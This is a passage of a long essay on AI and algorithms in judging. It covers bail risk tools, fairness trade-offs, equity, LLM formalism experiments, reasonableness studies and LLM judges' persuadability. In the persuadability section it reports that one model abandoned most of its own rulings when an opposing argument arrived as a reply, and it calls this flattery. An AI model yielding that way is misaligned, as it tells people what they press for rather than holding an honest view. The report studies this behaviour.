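This makes it difficult to prove that a judge has predicted badly, because she could always have had different values or known something that wasn't in the file. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, looked for errors that neither possibility could explain. He examined New York judges one by one, allowing each her own values and private information. His main assumption was that some characteristics, such as earlier missed court dates, matter to a judge only because they affect the risk. He then looked for decisions that no reasonable set of values could explain, in which a judge released one group of defendants and jailed another, although the first group missed court more often than the second could have if released.

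At least 20 percent of the judges failed this test. The others may have predicted well, or the test may not have been strict enough to detect their mistakes. The errors were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high risk, whom the judges treated too much alike. Letting an algorithm decide only these defendants' cases never worsened the overall result and could improve it by up to 20 percent, on a cautious measure that combined missed court dates with the number of people in jail. Letting it decide every case could make the result better or up to 25 percent worse, depending on the relative weight given to missed court dates and jailing.

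The New York study compared judges with an algorithm they never saw. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region where judges saw a tool's recommendation and often overruled it. To separate skill from leniency, it compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, so a judge who releases 70 percent of defendants is compared with the tool releasing 70 percent. If she overrules the tool only because she is more lenient, she does as well as it does, but if she overrules it because she thinks it is wrong about particular people, she does better or worse depending on whether she is right.

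Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. For nearly 70 percent of the judges, the overrides were no better than random choices. The 10 percent who beat the tool were only about six of the 62 judges in the study, which is a small number to base a theory on.

Those few judges used the recorded facts in much the same way as their colleagues, so their advantage must have come from information the tool didn't have. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances. They were also more likely to order treatment or counselling instead of demanding money. The less successful judges gave more weight to race, and to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing the case of someone who had been arrested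 for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, they also overreacted by jailing more low-risk defendants.

U exists, but most judges in this city lost more to noise than they gained from U. A court could not easily use judges' backgrounds to pick out its best forecasters and leave overrides to them. The better and worse judges were alike in age, politics and years of experience, and the only notable difference in background was that fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. A court would have to track its judges' accuracy for years to find the good forecasters, and many judges would resent it.

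### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first randomised trial of a risk assessment tool with real judges. They assigned cases for 30 months from 2017, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). They calculated a PSA score for every arrested person but randomised whether the judge saw it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrests from this trial.

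Randomisation offers a way around selective labels, the problem that nobody knows how defendants who weren't released would have behaved. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to be judged with the score and 1,000 without it. Without the score, a judge releases 750, of whom 150 miss court and 600 turn up. With the score, she releases 730, of whom 140 miss court and 590 turn up. Because the defendants were divided at random, each group should contain about the same number who would miss court if released. With the score, she released ten fewer of these people, so she must have imposed bail on ten more of them, which means ten fewer errors. By the same reasoning, she imposed bail on ten more people who would have turned up, which means ten more errors. The score changed some decisions but left the total number of errors the same.

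Seeing the tool's score made no significant difference to the judges' errors, whether the researchers looked at missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judges did pay some attention to it. They departed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases when they couldn't see it and in 24.5 percent when they could. These interim data covered about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and a small improvement could have gone undetected.

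Ben-Michael and colleagues then found that the tool alone would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did, especially on defendants who weren't white. They also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an LLM from 2024, and it was too harsh in the same way. This result is weak evidence about newer models and no evidence of how well an LLM applies legal rules, since the model received only a list of characteristics.

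This seems to contradict the research from New York and the mid-Atlantic city. Some of the difference probably comes from the tools and the places, but the studies also tested different things. Kleinberg and colleagues and Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm release as many people as the judges did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin comparison also tested the tool's threshold for how much risk warrants cash bail. When judges didn't see the score, the tool recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases and the judges imposed it in 25 percent. A tool that recommends bail so much more often will almost inevitably recommend it for more people who don't need it, even if it ranks them well.

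Other studies found larger effects on judges. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40 percent. A recommendation may partly shield a judge from blame if the defendant later commits a crime. Consistent with this, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal, with little change in how defendants behaved.

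The evidence on bail gives little support to the fear that judges simply obey the machine, which is the extreme form of automation bias. It gives just as little support to the hope that showing judges a better forecast is enough to improve their decisions.

### How much risk is too much?

A forecast has to pass a threshold before it leads to a decision, and where the threshold belongs depends on how bad each kind of error is. If p is the probability that a defendant will miss court, releasing him has an expected cost of p × (cost of a wrongful release). Jailing him costs (1 − p) × (cost of a wrongful jailing). Jail is the better choice only if

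p > cost of a wrongful jailing / (cost of a wrongful jailing + cost of a wrongful release)

If jailing a reliable person is as bad as releasing an unreliable one, the risk threshold for jail is 50 percent. If it is half as bad, the threshold falls to 33 percent, and if it is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67 percent. The defendant from the first section, with two missed court dates and a 35 percent risk, would be jailed at the 33 percent threshold but released at the other two. Whether judges did better than the Wisconsin tool also depends on how the errors are weighed. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judges were better only if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was better.

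The PSA shows how much the threshold matters. Its scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning them into a recommendation. In Wisconsin, the recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, in Utah, where the recommendations were far more lenient than the judges' decisions. In 52.7 percent of the Utah cases where the judge didn't see the score, the judge imposed cash bail although the tool recommended release without it. When judges saw the score, the figure was 46.1 percent. Utah's judges also decided from the papers alone, without a hearing, so the formula isn't the only difference between the trials.

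A further objection, from Imai and colleagues, is that a risk score estimates what will happen if the court does nothing, while the judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Of two people with the same high risk, one might stay out of trouble if he had to post bail, and the other might commit a crime either way. Bail makes some people riskier, perhaps because they lose a job while they look for the money. A risk score doesn't distinguish between these cases. Imai and colleagues propose scores that compare the likely outcomes of each option, but they haven't built one for courts, and it is harder to estimate two outcomes for each person than one.

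Forecasting covers even less of a sentencing decision than of a bail decision, because the judge also has to consider what the offender deserves, and that can conflict with the risk score. Young people reoffend more often, so a tool that uses age will tend to give a 19-year-old a higher score than a 45-year-old with the same record, yet many people think the 19-year-old is less to blame. The judge may give more weight to blame or to public safety, but a more accurate score won't help her choose between them.

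### Two kinds of equal treatment

A court can use the same tool and the same threshold for everyone and still treat groups differently. The controversy over COMPAS led researchers to define fairness more precisely, and they found that some attractive definitions are incompatible.

The 1,000 defendants from before, 30 percent of whom would miss court, are group A. Group B also has 1,000 defendants, but only 15 percent of them would miss court. If the tool makes errors at the same rates in both groups, it flags 90 of the 150 people in B who would miss court and 255 of the 850 who would turn up. So 26 percent of the people flagged in B would miss court, compared with 46 percent in A. A flag therefore indicates a lower risk in B, and a judge who treats it the same way in both groups is being too hard on group B.

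Making a flag equally reliable in both groups would fix this. If the tool still has to catch 60 percent of those who would miss court, it can wrongly flag only about 12 percent of the people in group B who would appear in court, while it still wrongly flags 30 percent in group A. Someone who would appear is then more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, which many people would also call unfair.

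The conflict follows from the formula for the share of flags that are correct:

share correct = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × w)

Here b is the share of the group who would miss court, h is the share of those people the tool flags, and w is the share of reliable people it wrongly flags. If h and w are the same for both groups but b differs, the share of flags that are correct must also differ, unless the tool never wrongly flags anyone. A better tool makes this gap smaller, but at an AUC of around 0.7 it will often be large.

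Most studies of pretrial tools compare predictive accuracy across groups but not error rates. In the 11 studies that Desmarais and colleagues reviewed, the tools generally predicted about equally well for different racial and ethnic groups, though three studies found them less accurate for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that comparing error rates might have produced different results. The base rates are also disputable, because if the police make more arrests in one neighbourhood for the same behaviour, its residents will have a higher rate of rearrest without being more dangerous.

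The same arithmetic applies to a judge who never uses a tool. She still makes both kinds of error, in groups with different base rates, so she will violate at least one of the two definitions. Finding out which is much harder, because she doesn't write down her probabilities and sees too few cases for reliable statistics. With a tool, the court can calculate both measures in advance, and somebody then has to decide which inequality to accept.

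## Applying rules, and knowing when a rule should give way

The rent claim involves almost no forecasting. The hardest question is whether the judge may set aside the written-notice clause because the landlord had told the tenant that a call would be enough. Philosophers have discussed such cases since Aristotle, and researchers have begun to test how LLMs handle rules and standards.

### The ring and the park

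In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says the difficulty arises because laws are general. A lawmaker has to write for what usually happens, knowing that some cases will be different. In those cases, Aristotle wants the judge to decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been present and known the facts. He calls this equity and compares it to the soft lead rulers that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone. His example in the *Rhetoric* is a law against wounding people with iron. A man who hits someone while wearing an iron ring breaks the letter of this law, although the lawmaker presumably did not have rings in mind.

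Aristotle had limited trust in judges, though. In the *Rhetoric*, he also advises lawmakers to settle as much as they can in advance, because lawmakers have time to think, whereas judges decide quickly and may like or hate the people they are judging.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a related difficulty in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Sometimes the words of a rule don't settle whether it applies, which he called open texture. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a lorry, but its words don't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule wanted a quiet park and never had to choose between quiet and toy cars, so studying the word "vehicle" more closely won't resolve the question.

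Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a man has a heart attack by the pond and the ban on vehicles would keep the ambulance out, so the council adds an exception for emergency vehicles. The following summer, the ambulance is 40 minutes away, so a neighbour drives across the grass in her own car to take someone to hospital. The council widens the exception to any vehicle used in an emergency. Then somebody drives in to rescue a dog, and a court has to decide whether that was an emergency. The council has replaced its rule with a standard and still hasn't foreseen every case.

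Eric Alston and William Lehr, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), conclude that no algorithm can replace judgement here. They argue that law rests on human values, which people continue to contest and renegotiate. They point to situations the law didn't anticipate, standards that don't settle whether a case meets them, and considerations that can't be measured on a common scale.

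An LLM will nevertheless answer a question like the one about the toy car, and at least one judge has consulted one on such a question. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, according to UChicago News, although the case was decided on other grounds. Kieffaber (2026) compares his opinion to the computer Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), by contrast, argues that LLMs' readings of legal texts are brittle and often arbitrary.

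### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether an LLM follows the law more strictly than judges do. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Spamann and Kloehn (2016), reported in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*. The judges had spent 55 minutes on a slightly adapted version of a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Spamann and Kloehn counted 32 judges, though Posner and Saran give the number as 31.

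The researchers made four versions of the case by independently varying whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no bearing on the legal issue, and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Law professors predicted that precedent would have the stronger effect, but it was the sympathetic portrayal that mattered to the judges.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, the opposite of the human judges. Law students in the same experiment had behaved as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked. They call it a formalist, meaning that it decides by the legal materials alone.

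Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent they used as weak, and a judge may be correct to give a weak precedent little weight. A model that gives it a lot of weight may be misapplying the law, so the results don't show that the model applied the law more accurately than the judges.

### GPT-5 and the car accident

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, used a later model, GPT-5, and a more technical question. It borrowed a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). Two people from the same state, either Kansas or Nebraska, have a car accident in the other, and the lawsuit takes place in a third state, either Wyoming or South Dakota. The judge first has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies.

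To choose which state's law applies, Wyoming uses a rule, the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota uses a standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann also varied which party was more sympathetic, which brought the number of versions to eight. Each judge had 50 minutes for one version.

GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in every case and the judges did so in 52 percent, according to *AI jako soudce*, a report in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92, OpenAI's o4-mini 79, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both 50. The list includes no Claude model and nothing released in 2026. Newer models from Google and OpenAI did better than older ones, so today's would probably score 100 percent too, but the magazine reports no test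 of them.

The score depends on which answers count as correct. In the Wyoming versions, the correct answer is the law of the state where the accident happened, which is hard to dispute. In the South Dakota versions, it is the law of the state where both parties live, according to the French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*. Klerman and Spamann assumed that South Dakota's standard produces this result. Posner and Saran adopt the assumption, but in a passage quoted by users of the forum Hacker News, they concede that a judge who departs from it may only be exercising the discretion that a standard allows. So in half of the versions, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the researchers' reading of a standard.

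The judges probably weren't guessing, even though they followed the law only 52 percent of the time overall. They followed it about 77 percent of the time in Wyoming and less than half the time in South Dakota. If the two groups were the same size, the overall figure implies about 27 percent in South Dakota, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Klerman and Spamann's summary for Lutzi (2023), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, suggests why. Judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to use the law of the accident state instead, which was the traditional American rule. Many judges in both groups seem to have applied that rule, which gave the right answer only in Wyoming. With 61 judges, these percentages are rough, and the difference between the two states wasn't statistically significant.

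The model's perfect score also comes from only eight versions of a single case. One commenter on Hacker News points out that federal judges usually leave such technical questions to their clerks. Another wonders whether the original study was in GPT-5's training data. That is possible, but the study could also have been in GPT-4.1's training data, and that model scored only 50 percent, so careful application of the law is the likelier explanation.

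### Bias, error or wisdom?

Posner and Saran doubt that formalism makes a good judge. In the first paper, they argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes this passage with approval. Posner and Saran also suggest that GPT-4o did worse than the judges, because it decided like the students, and few people think students make better judges than professionals.

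This argument requires that rules sometimes lead to injustice, that experienced judges can tell when they do, and that the judges in the experiments were responding to such injustice. The example of the ambulance at the edge of the park shows that rules sometimes lead to injustice. It is much more doubtful that the judges in the experiments were responding to it.

In the war-crimes appeal, the legal issue was the same whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. Equity responds to facts that the lawmaker failed to foresee, but any lawmaker can foresee that some defendants will be more likeable than others. Unless likeability is a good reason to decide an appeal differently, the experiment found bias, though in an April 2026 lecture Posner called the effect marginal.

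In the car-accident case, the judges didn't favour the sympathetic party, so sympathy can't explain why they departed from the law. Habit explains much of it, and Posner mentions that judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. Some judges also avoided a law that capped damages, perhaps because they thought the cap unfair to an injured person, and this comes closest to wisdom. But Aristotle wanted judges to complete what lawmakers had left unfinished. A cap is normally a legislature's deliberate choice, and a judge who avoids it because she disagrees with it is overruling the legislature.

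The comparison with students is also weaker than it looks. Posner asked in his lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people wouldn't, but that is partly because students have never run a trial or had to decide which of two witnesses was lying, and the experiment tested neither skill. Judges who decide differently from students may have learned something since law school, but they may also have forgotten something, and experience did not make New York's bail judges good at forecasting.

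A better defence of human judges relies on empathy rather than sympathy. Empathy means understanding how a situation looks to someone else, whether or not one likes them. A judge who has rented a flat may see at once why a tenant with no heating rings the landlord instead of writing to him. She may then ask what the landlord said on the phone, and the whole question of equity depends on his reply. An LLM might ask the same question, having learned from many written accounts of broken boilers, but living through a cold winter surely helps a person think of it.

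Yet people empathise most easily with those who resemble them. A judge who owns three flats and has never rented one may find the landlord's position easier to imagine. A tenant who is rude in court has the same claim to a reduction as a charming one, and a judge who decided by the legal materials alone would grant it. Even a judge who likes neither side can use fairness as a pretext. Lord Sumption, then a justice of the UK Supreme Court, complained in a 2017 lecture, *A Question of Taste*, that judges had used "commercial common sense" to depart from what the parties to a contract had written.

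Neither experiment included a case in which the rule clearly ought to have given way, so neither could show whether judges or models recognise one. The rent claim could be turned into such a test with three versions. In the first, the tenant telephones because the landlord has told her that a call is enough. In the second, she telephones because she hasn't read the lease. In the third, she hasn't read the lease either, but she is a nurse who looks after her sick mother. A good judge, human or machine, should treat the second and third tenants alike and the first differently, because she relied on the landlord's word. Posner and Saran's results suggest that GPT-4o would have ignored the sick mother, but we can't tell from them whether it would have noticed the landlord's promise.

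### Twenty-six models on what is reasonable

Courts only occasionally set a clear rule aside, but they apply standards such as "reasonable" all the time. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about reasonable quantities to 26 LLMs from six companies, all released in 2024 or 2025. The questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, and how many weeks late a building project may run. Each model answered every question 20 times. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of about 250 people, and asked another 250 for the ideal quantity instead of the reasonable one.

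The models' answers were fairly close to people's overall. The distributions differed measurably on 23 of the 25 questions, but the gap was moderate on most of them. None of the statistical tests found a difference on the other two, which concerned construction delays and how many inappropriate comments from a colleague someone should put up with before reporting them. The match on inappropriate comments is impressive because the models could not have taken a reasonable number from a reference book.

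Patel and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that the typical answers were never wildly apart. Some of the medians (the middle answer when all the answers are in order) were a long way from each other:

| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
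| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |

The models favoured the government more than people did in the first three rows, and companies more in the last two. They also rated a company liable for pollution as less likely to pollute again. This is worrying for a court, since the state or a company is often one of the parties. But the researchers hadn't designed the questions to detect this pattern, and some answers don't fit it. For example, the models set a lower fee than the human participants did for a permit to demonstrate in a public park.

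Existing law may explain some of the gap. US federal law generally gives the government 90 days to remove an immigrant after a final order, so the models may have reproduced the statutory limit while the human participants gave their own opinion. If so, the models' answers didn't reflect a bias towards the government as such. But they would still have used a number chosen by a legislature to answer a question about what is reasonable, and people ask that question partly to criticise what the authorities do.

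The models' answers were also closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to those of other participants. These differences were consistent but small, and the human groups disagreed significantly on only three questions.

### When everyone gets the same answer

On most questions, the models' answers varied less than people's did. The models almost always answered 24 hours for a landlord's notice, 50 dollars for the permit, and 5 percent for the car maker's safety spending. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes treat a standard as if it were a rule.

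The study can't quite establish that the models treat standards as rules. The questions contained no facts about a particular flat or tenant, and the researchers told the models to give a number without reasoning. A consistent judge should also give the same answer when asked the same question 20 times. A model treats a standard as a rule only if it still answers "24 hours" when water is coming through the ceiling, or when the tenant works nights and has asked for more warning. Human judges can make that mistake too, as the South Dakota version of the car-accident case showed.

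Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, ran the same scenario thousands of times in separate sessions, changing one detail, such as whether a precaution was common practice or rare. He could then measure how much the detail affected the model's verdict and compare that with its effect on people. In judging whether someone had been careless, some models gave more weight to what others usually do than to whether the precaution was worth its cost. Ordinary people do the same, although textbooks on the economics of law recommend the opposite. So at least some models adjust a standard to the circumstances. But they often weighted the factors differently from people, and in a close case the weights decide the result.

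Uniform answers appeal to anyone who has read about how much asylum judges' decisions vary. Suppose a hundred tenants live in equally cold flats, and human judges would give them rent reductions of between 20 and 50 percent. If a model gives each of them 30 percent, no tenant does worse than her neighbour because of the judge she got. But the answers are uniform only if every court uses the same model, and different models can give very different answers.

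Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study of whether LLMs favour breaking a contract. A supplier might promise goods to one buyer for 10,000 euros and then get an offer of 15,000 from another. Breaking the first contract would cost the first buyer 2,000 euros. Some lawyers and most economists see nothing wrong with taking the better offer and paying the 2,000 in compensation. Many other people think the supplier should keep the promise. The models had picked up at least one human distinction, since they seemed to treat a contract's price for non-performance as a sign that the parties had accepted the possibility of a breach.

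The same instruction, however, affected the models differently. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 to act as the client's attorney, its tendency to favour breach rose by 24.4 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 21. GPT-5's didn't change because it was already at its ceiling. Lawyers also disagree about breach, but a client can ask a second lawyer, and a panel of appeal judges can include judges who hold each view. A ministry that buys one model for all its courts would be choosing one view of how much promises matter, probably without noticing, and the next software update might change that view.

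### Can a model learn discretion?

Some of what Aristotle called equity has since become ordinary law. In many legal systems, a landlord who tells a tenant that a call is enough can't later rely on a clause requiring a letter. English lawyers call this estoppel, and German courts can reach a similar result through the duty of good faith. Even a thoroughly formalist LLM might therefore decide the rent claim justly by applying such a doctrine. This is a serious point in favour of machines, because it limits the problem to injustices that the law can't yet remedy.

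For those cases, the court could tell the model to depart from a rule whenever following it would be unjust. The attempts to make GPT-4o behave like a human judge are not encouraging, although newer models may follow such instructions better. The instruction is also a standard, so its effect depends on what the model takes to be unjust. If the court lists what counts as unjust, the list becomes another set of rules and will leave something out, as the council's exceptions did. A model that responds too readily to the instruction would depart from rules too often, since any losing party can argue that the rule is unjust in their case.

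Judges explain their decisions in terms of rules and precedents, even where something else may have influenced them, and LLMs trained on real judgments learn from those explanations. Posner calls this the "paradox of the official story". On this account, a model is more formalist than the judges because it has learned how they justify decisions rather than how they reach them.

Developers could instead train a model on the outcomes of cases, including those in which judges departed from the rule. But a model trained on the outcomes of the war-crimes experiment would have learned to favour likeable defendants, and one trained on those of the car-accident experiment would have learned to apply Wyoming's rule in South Dakota. Someone would have to mark which departures were wise. A panel of experienced appeal judges could do this, and the resulting model might be better than any now available.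 But like Aristotle's lawmaker, the panel would be deciding in advance which kinds of injustice count in cases it had never seen.

### When past decisions supply the pattern

In 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer in a café in Paisley, near Glasgow, and said she found the remains of a snail in the bottle. A friend had paid for it, so Donoghue had no contract with anyone. In 1929 a Scottish court rejected very similar claims over mice in ginger beer. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by three votes to two that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people who consume its products. Much of the modern law of negligence grew out of that judgment.

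A model trained on the decisions available in 1931 would probably have found for the manufacturer, as two of the five judges did. That ruling would have had good legal grounds, and the measure used in *Silicon Formalism* might have counted the majority's decision as an error.

Formalists can reply that changing the law is a job for parliament. A machine would apply a new statute everywhere on the day it took effect, whereas some judges in the car-accident experiment were still following a rule that South Dakota had abandoned. But parliaments have limited time, and a statute on defective products would have contained words such as "reasonable", which courts would then have had to interpret. LLMs can also do more than repeat old results. The past decisions they learn from include many in which a court changed its mind, and the arguments that persuaded it, and a current model could surely write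 a good speech for Donoghue.

It is easier to write an argument for an exception to a rule than to know when to accept it. Courts usually find out through disagreement between judges. If ten judges in a hundred begin to give tenants in cold flats half off their rent instead of 30 percent, some landlords will appeal, and a higher court will have to consider whether the ten are right. If a single model gives 30 percent every time, a tenant can still appeal, but her lawyer will have no favourable judgments to cite. The next model will then be trained on thousands more judgments that give 30 percent, most of which an earlier model wrote.

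Posner doesn't expect machines to replace judges soon, partly because courts belong to a complicated system of hierarchies and public pressures that would be hard to reproduce. For a case that could go either way, he said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A court could preserve some of that argument by using several different models and sending a case to a human judge when their answers differ. Donoghue's case would probably have gone to a human judge under this system, but a claim on which every model gave the same answer would not, even if all the models had learned the same outdated rule.

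## Hearing the parties and finding the facts

Much of the rent claim depends on what the landlord said on the phone. A hearing lets the judge question both people who were on the call, which may help her get the facts right. It also gives the tenant a chance to put her side to the person who will decide, and many people think she is owed that even if nothing she says affects the result. A court can achieve either of these aims without the other. A judge could listen patiently to both sides and still believe the wrong one, and a court with a recording of the call could get the facts right without letting anyone speak.

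### Two memories of a phone call

Witnesses can contradict each other without lying. A tenant may say that her landlord made a promise about the rent, while he sincerely remembers promising only to repair the heating. A judge usually begins with undisputed facts, such as a phone bill that shows a nine-minute call on 4 December. She then compares each account with those facts, with what the same person said earlier, and with how people normally behave. For example, a call only to report a broken boiler would not normally last nine minutes. She can also ask about things that neither side mentioned. If the landlord insists that he never discusses rent by phone, she may ask how he and the tenant agreed on a late payment the previous spring. If the judge still can't decide, the burden of proof settles the matter, probably against the tenant, because the tenant is relying on the promise.

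A system that gets only the documents starts work after each side has chosen what to send. The file may omit an important fact, such as a late payment, because nobody saw that it mattered. An LLM could ask about such facts in a chat, so this isn't a fixed limit of the technology. But a court would have to give it that job, and Posner and Saran's experiments didn't test whether it could do it, since their models received facts that somebody else had already settled.

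Some judges also trust documents more than memories. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*, an English commercial case from 2013, the judge, George Leggatt, thought it best to rely little on witnesses' memories and to work from the documents and known facts. He valued cross-examination mostly as a way of testing the documents. His approach suits machines when there is a large written record, as in a dispute between two banks with 50,000 emails, but it is less useful when a landlord and tenant's only record of a conversation is a phone bill.

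Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, simulated hearings using the files of 100 real Chinese civil cases. LLMs played the judge, the plaintiff and the defendant, and went through the evidence and argued about it before the judge model wrote its judgment. Another LLM scored each judgment against the real court's. With three different judge models, judgments written after the simulated hearing scored between 1.6 and 7.5 percent higher than those the same model wrote straight from the facts. The largest gain for each model was in working out who was liable for what.

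These gains are small, but the simulation could test only part of what a hearing does. A model playing the tenant can argue from the file, but it has no experience of living in the flat, so it can't recall new evidence such as a photograph of a thermometer. The judge model also relied on facts that the real court had already established. When the researchers removed those facts from a subset of 30 cases, the model's score fell by about a tenth.

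### Can a judge see who is lying?

Research gives little support to a common argument for live hearings, that a judge has to see the witnesses because their demeanour (expression, tone and manner) helps her decide whom to believe. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether somebody was lying. On average they were right 54 percent of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. They recognised 61 percent of the true statements and 47 percent of the lies.

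Suppose 100 honest witnesses and 100 liars testify before a judge who detects lies as well as people did in studies. She disbelieves 47 of the liars and 39 of the honest witnesses, so almost half of the people she takes for liars are telling the truth. Experience doesn't seem to help much, since people whose work involves catching liars did no better than others. Speakers who were anxious to be believed also tended to look dishonest, which could hurt honest people who stand to lose their homes at a hearing.

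Most of these experiments used short statements from strangers with little to lose, and the listeners usually couldn't ask questions or check anything. A judge can do both, so she may well do better than 54 percent. If she does, her advantage comes from asking about the late payment rather than from watching the landlord's face while he answers. If faces reveal as little as these results suggest, a machine with a camera would also struggle to tell from his face whether he is lying.

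### Twenty LLM judges and four advocates

Courts normally learn about a case from people who are trying to win it, and some of them argue better than others. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how much the quality of argument affects an LLM judge's decisions.

They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so that competent lawyers could defend either result. Four models of differing ability acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty judge configurations (different models, or the same model with more or less reasoning) then received the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, always by two different advocates. Chance decided which advocate argued for which side. If the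 arguments made no difference, each advocate should therefore win half the time. For any two advocates, A and B, the measure of persuadability is

persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| / (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials out of 100 and B wins 25, the result is 50 / 200 = 0.25. A judge who is never swayed by advocacy scores 0, and one who always sides with the same advocate scores 0.5.

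Every judge model favoured the better advocate, although the 15 cases had the same facts and law throughout. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the better one won between 58 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge model (scores of 0.08 to 0.20). With the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the better advocate won between 63 and 91 percent of the time.

Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests. In one, they swapped the order in which the parties and their arguments appeared. In the other, they had the model decide a case without any arguments, then gave it only GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result, either as a fresh case or as a reply to the model's own decision.

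| Judge model | Better advocate wins (most unequal pair) | Result changes when the order is swapped | Gives way to one side's argument, fresh case | Gives way, as a reply to its own decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the later tests) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
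| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano seems to have scored as the most independent judge in the first column because it couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one. The other columns show that it accepted most arguments when given only one side, and when given both, its answer often depended on which came first. The large commercial models were swayed much less by a single argument, so their lower scores probably reflect a view of the case.

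The effect of order may be smaller than it looks for some of the large models. Without arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer 92 percent of the time, and at that rate two runs will give different answers up to 15 percent of the time. Its 11 percent in the table could therefore be ordinary instability. Claude was more consistent without arguments, at 97 percent, so order does seem to matter for Claude.

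Claude's last figure is the most troubling for a court. The model rarely gave way when the opposing argument was part of a new case, but it abandoned more than half of its decisions when the same argument came as a reply. Chief Justice Bell worries about this kind of flattery. If a court let the losing side discuss the ruling with such a model without the winner present, very few of its rulings would remain final for long.

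### When a judge should change her mind

A hearing is pointless if nobody can change the judge's mind. Suttle and Lillis accept this, but they don't claim to know how persuadable a judge should be. That depends on what persuades her. Suppose the tenant points out that the landlord accepted a phone call as notice of a burst pipe last year. A judge who hadn't thought of that should take it into account, whether it comes from a barrister or in a misspelt email. If the landlord's lawyer then repeats his earlier points in more elegant prose, he adds nothing to the case, and a judge who now sides with him is yielding to his skill as a writer.

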